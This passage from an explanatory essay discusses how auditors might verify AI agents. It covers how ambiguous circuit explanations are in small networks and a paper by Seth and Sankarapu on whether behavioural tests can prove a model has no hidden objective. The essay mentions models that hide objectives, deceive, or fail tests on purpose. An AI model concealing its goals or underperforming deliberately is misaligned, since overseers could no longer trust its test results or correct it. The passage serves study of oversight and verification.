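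The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four logic problems at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

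All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody knows whether the ambiguity is as severe in large models. Some of the ambiguity may be harmless, because a network with spare neurons may actually compute XOR in several places at once, and then the circuits are not all competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need only help people predict and control the network. They doubt that simplicity can identify the right explanation, because a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject one.

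As with reward functions, an auditor may not need to narrow the explanations down to one. If the commission affects the choice of supplier in every explanation that fits the evidence, the auditor can conclude that the agent breaks the rule, even if the auditor doesn't know exactly how the agent computes its choices.

### When laws ask for proof of absence

Seth and Sankarapu consider what the limits of behavioural evidence mean for the law. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that AI systems have no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but mostly accept behavioural tests, which a model can pass while concealing its objective. Their paper sorts claims into four types.

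| Claim about the model | Is behavioural evidence sufficient? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or lack of robustness is within set limits | Yes | No |
| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

One success can show that a model has a capability. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability if the model can fail on purpose, and the table leaves out claims of this kind. Secret random checks can also establish an upper limit on how often a model deceives, if the checker can recognise deception.

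The paper's account of the law is open to question. Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four, including California's SB-53, against the original texts. By their account, SB-53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that, for such reports to be meaningful, developers must also show that a model has no hidden objective. They acknowledge that regulators may deliberately ask for good procedures because certainty is unattainable.

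Regulators accept statistical evidence for aircraft and medical devices, and a defender of behavioural tests could cite this as a precedent. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail much better than how agents fail. Butler and Finelli's calculations for aircraft software also weaken the comparison.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile. They propose a voluntary trial that would combine three kinds of evidence: a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce each result on secure hardware. Agreement between the methods would be better evidence than any one result, but the methods could share a fault, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. For example,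 if all three rely on the same labelled examples, mistakes in the labels could distort all three results.

The trial would cover only claims that a verifier can decide from a set of test examples, such as the claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. It would not cover the claims that most concern Seth and Sankarapu, because no set of test examples can decide whether a model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

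A company can also avoid some of these questions by restricting what the agent can do. If the payment system rejects every order above £10,000, the agent cannot exceed the cap, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such controls limit risk only while they work and establish nothing about the model itself. The payment system also could not enforce the commission rule.
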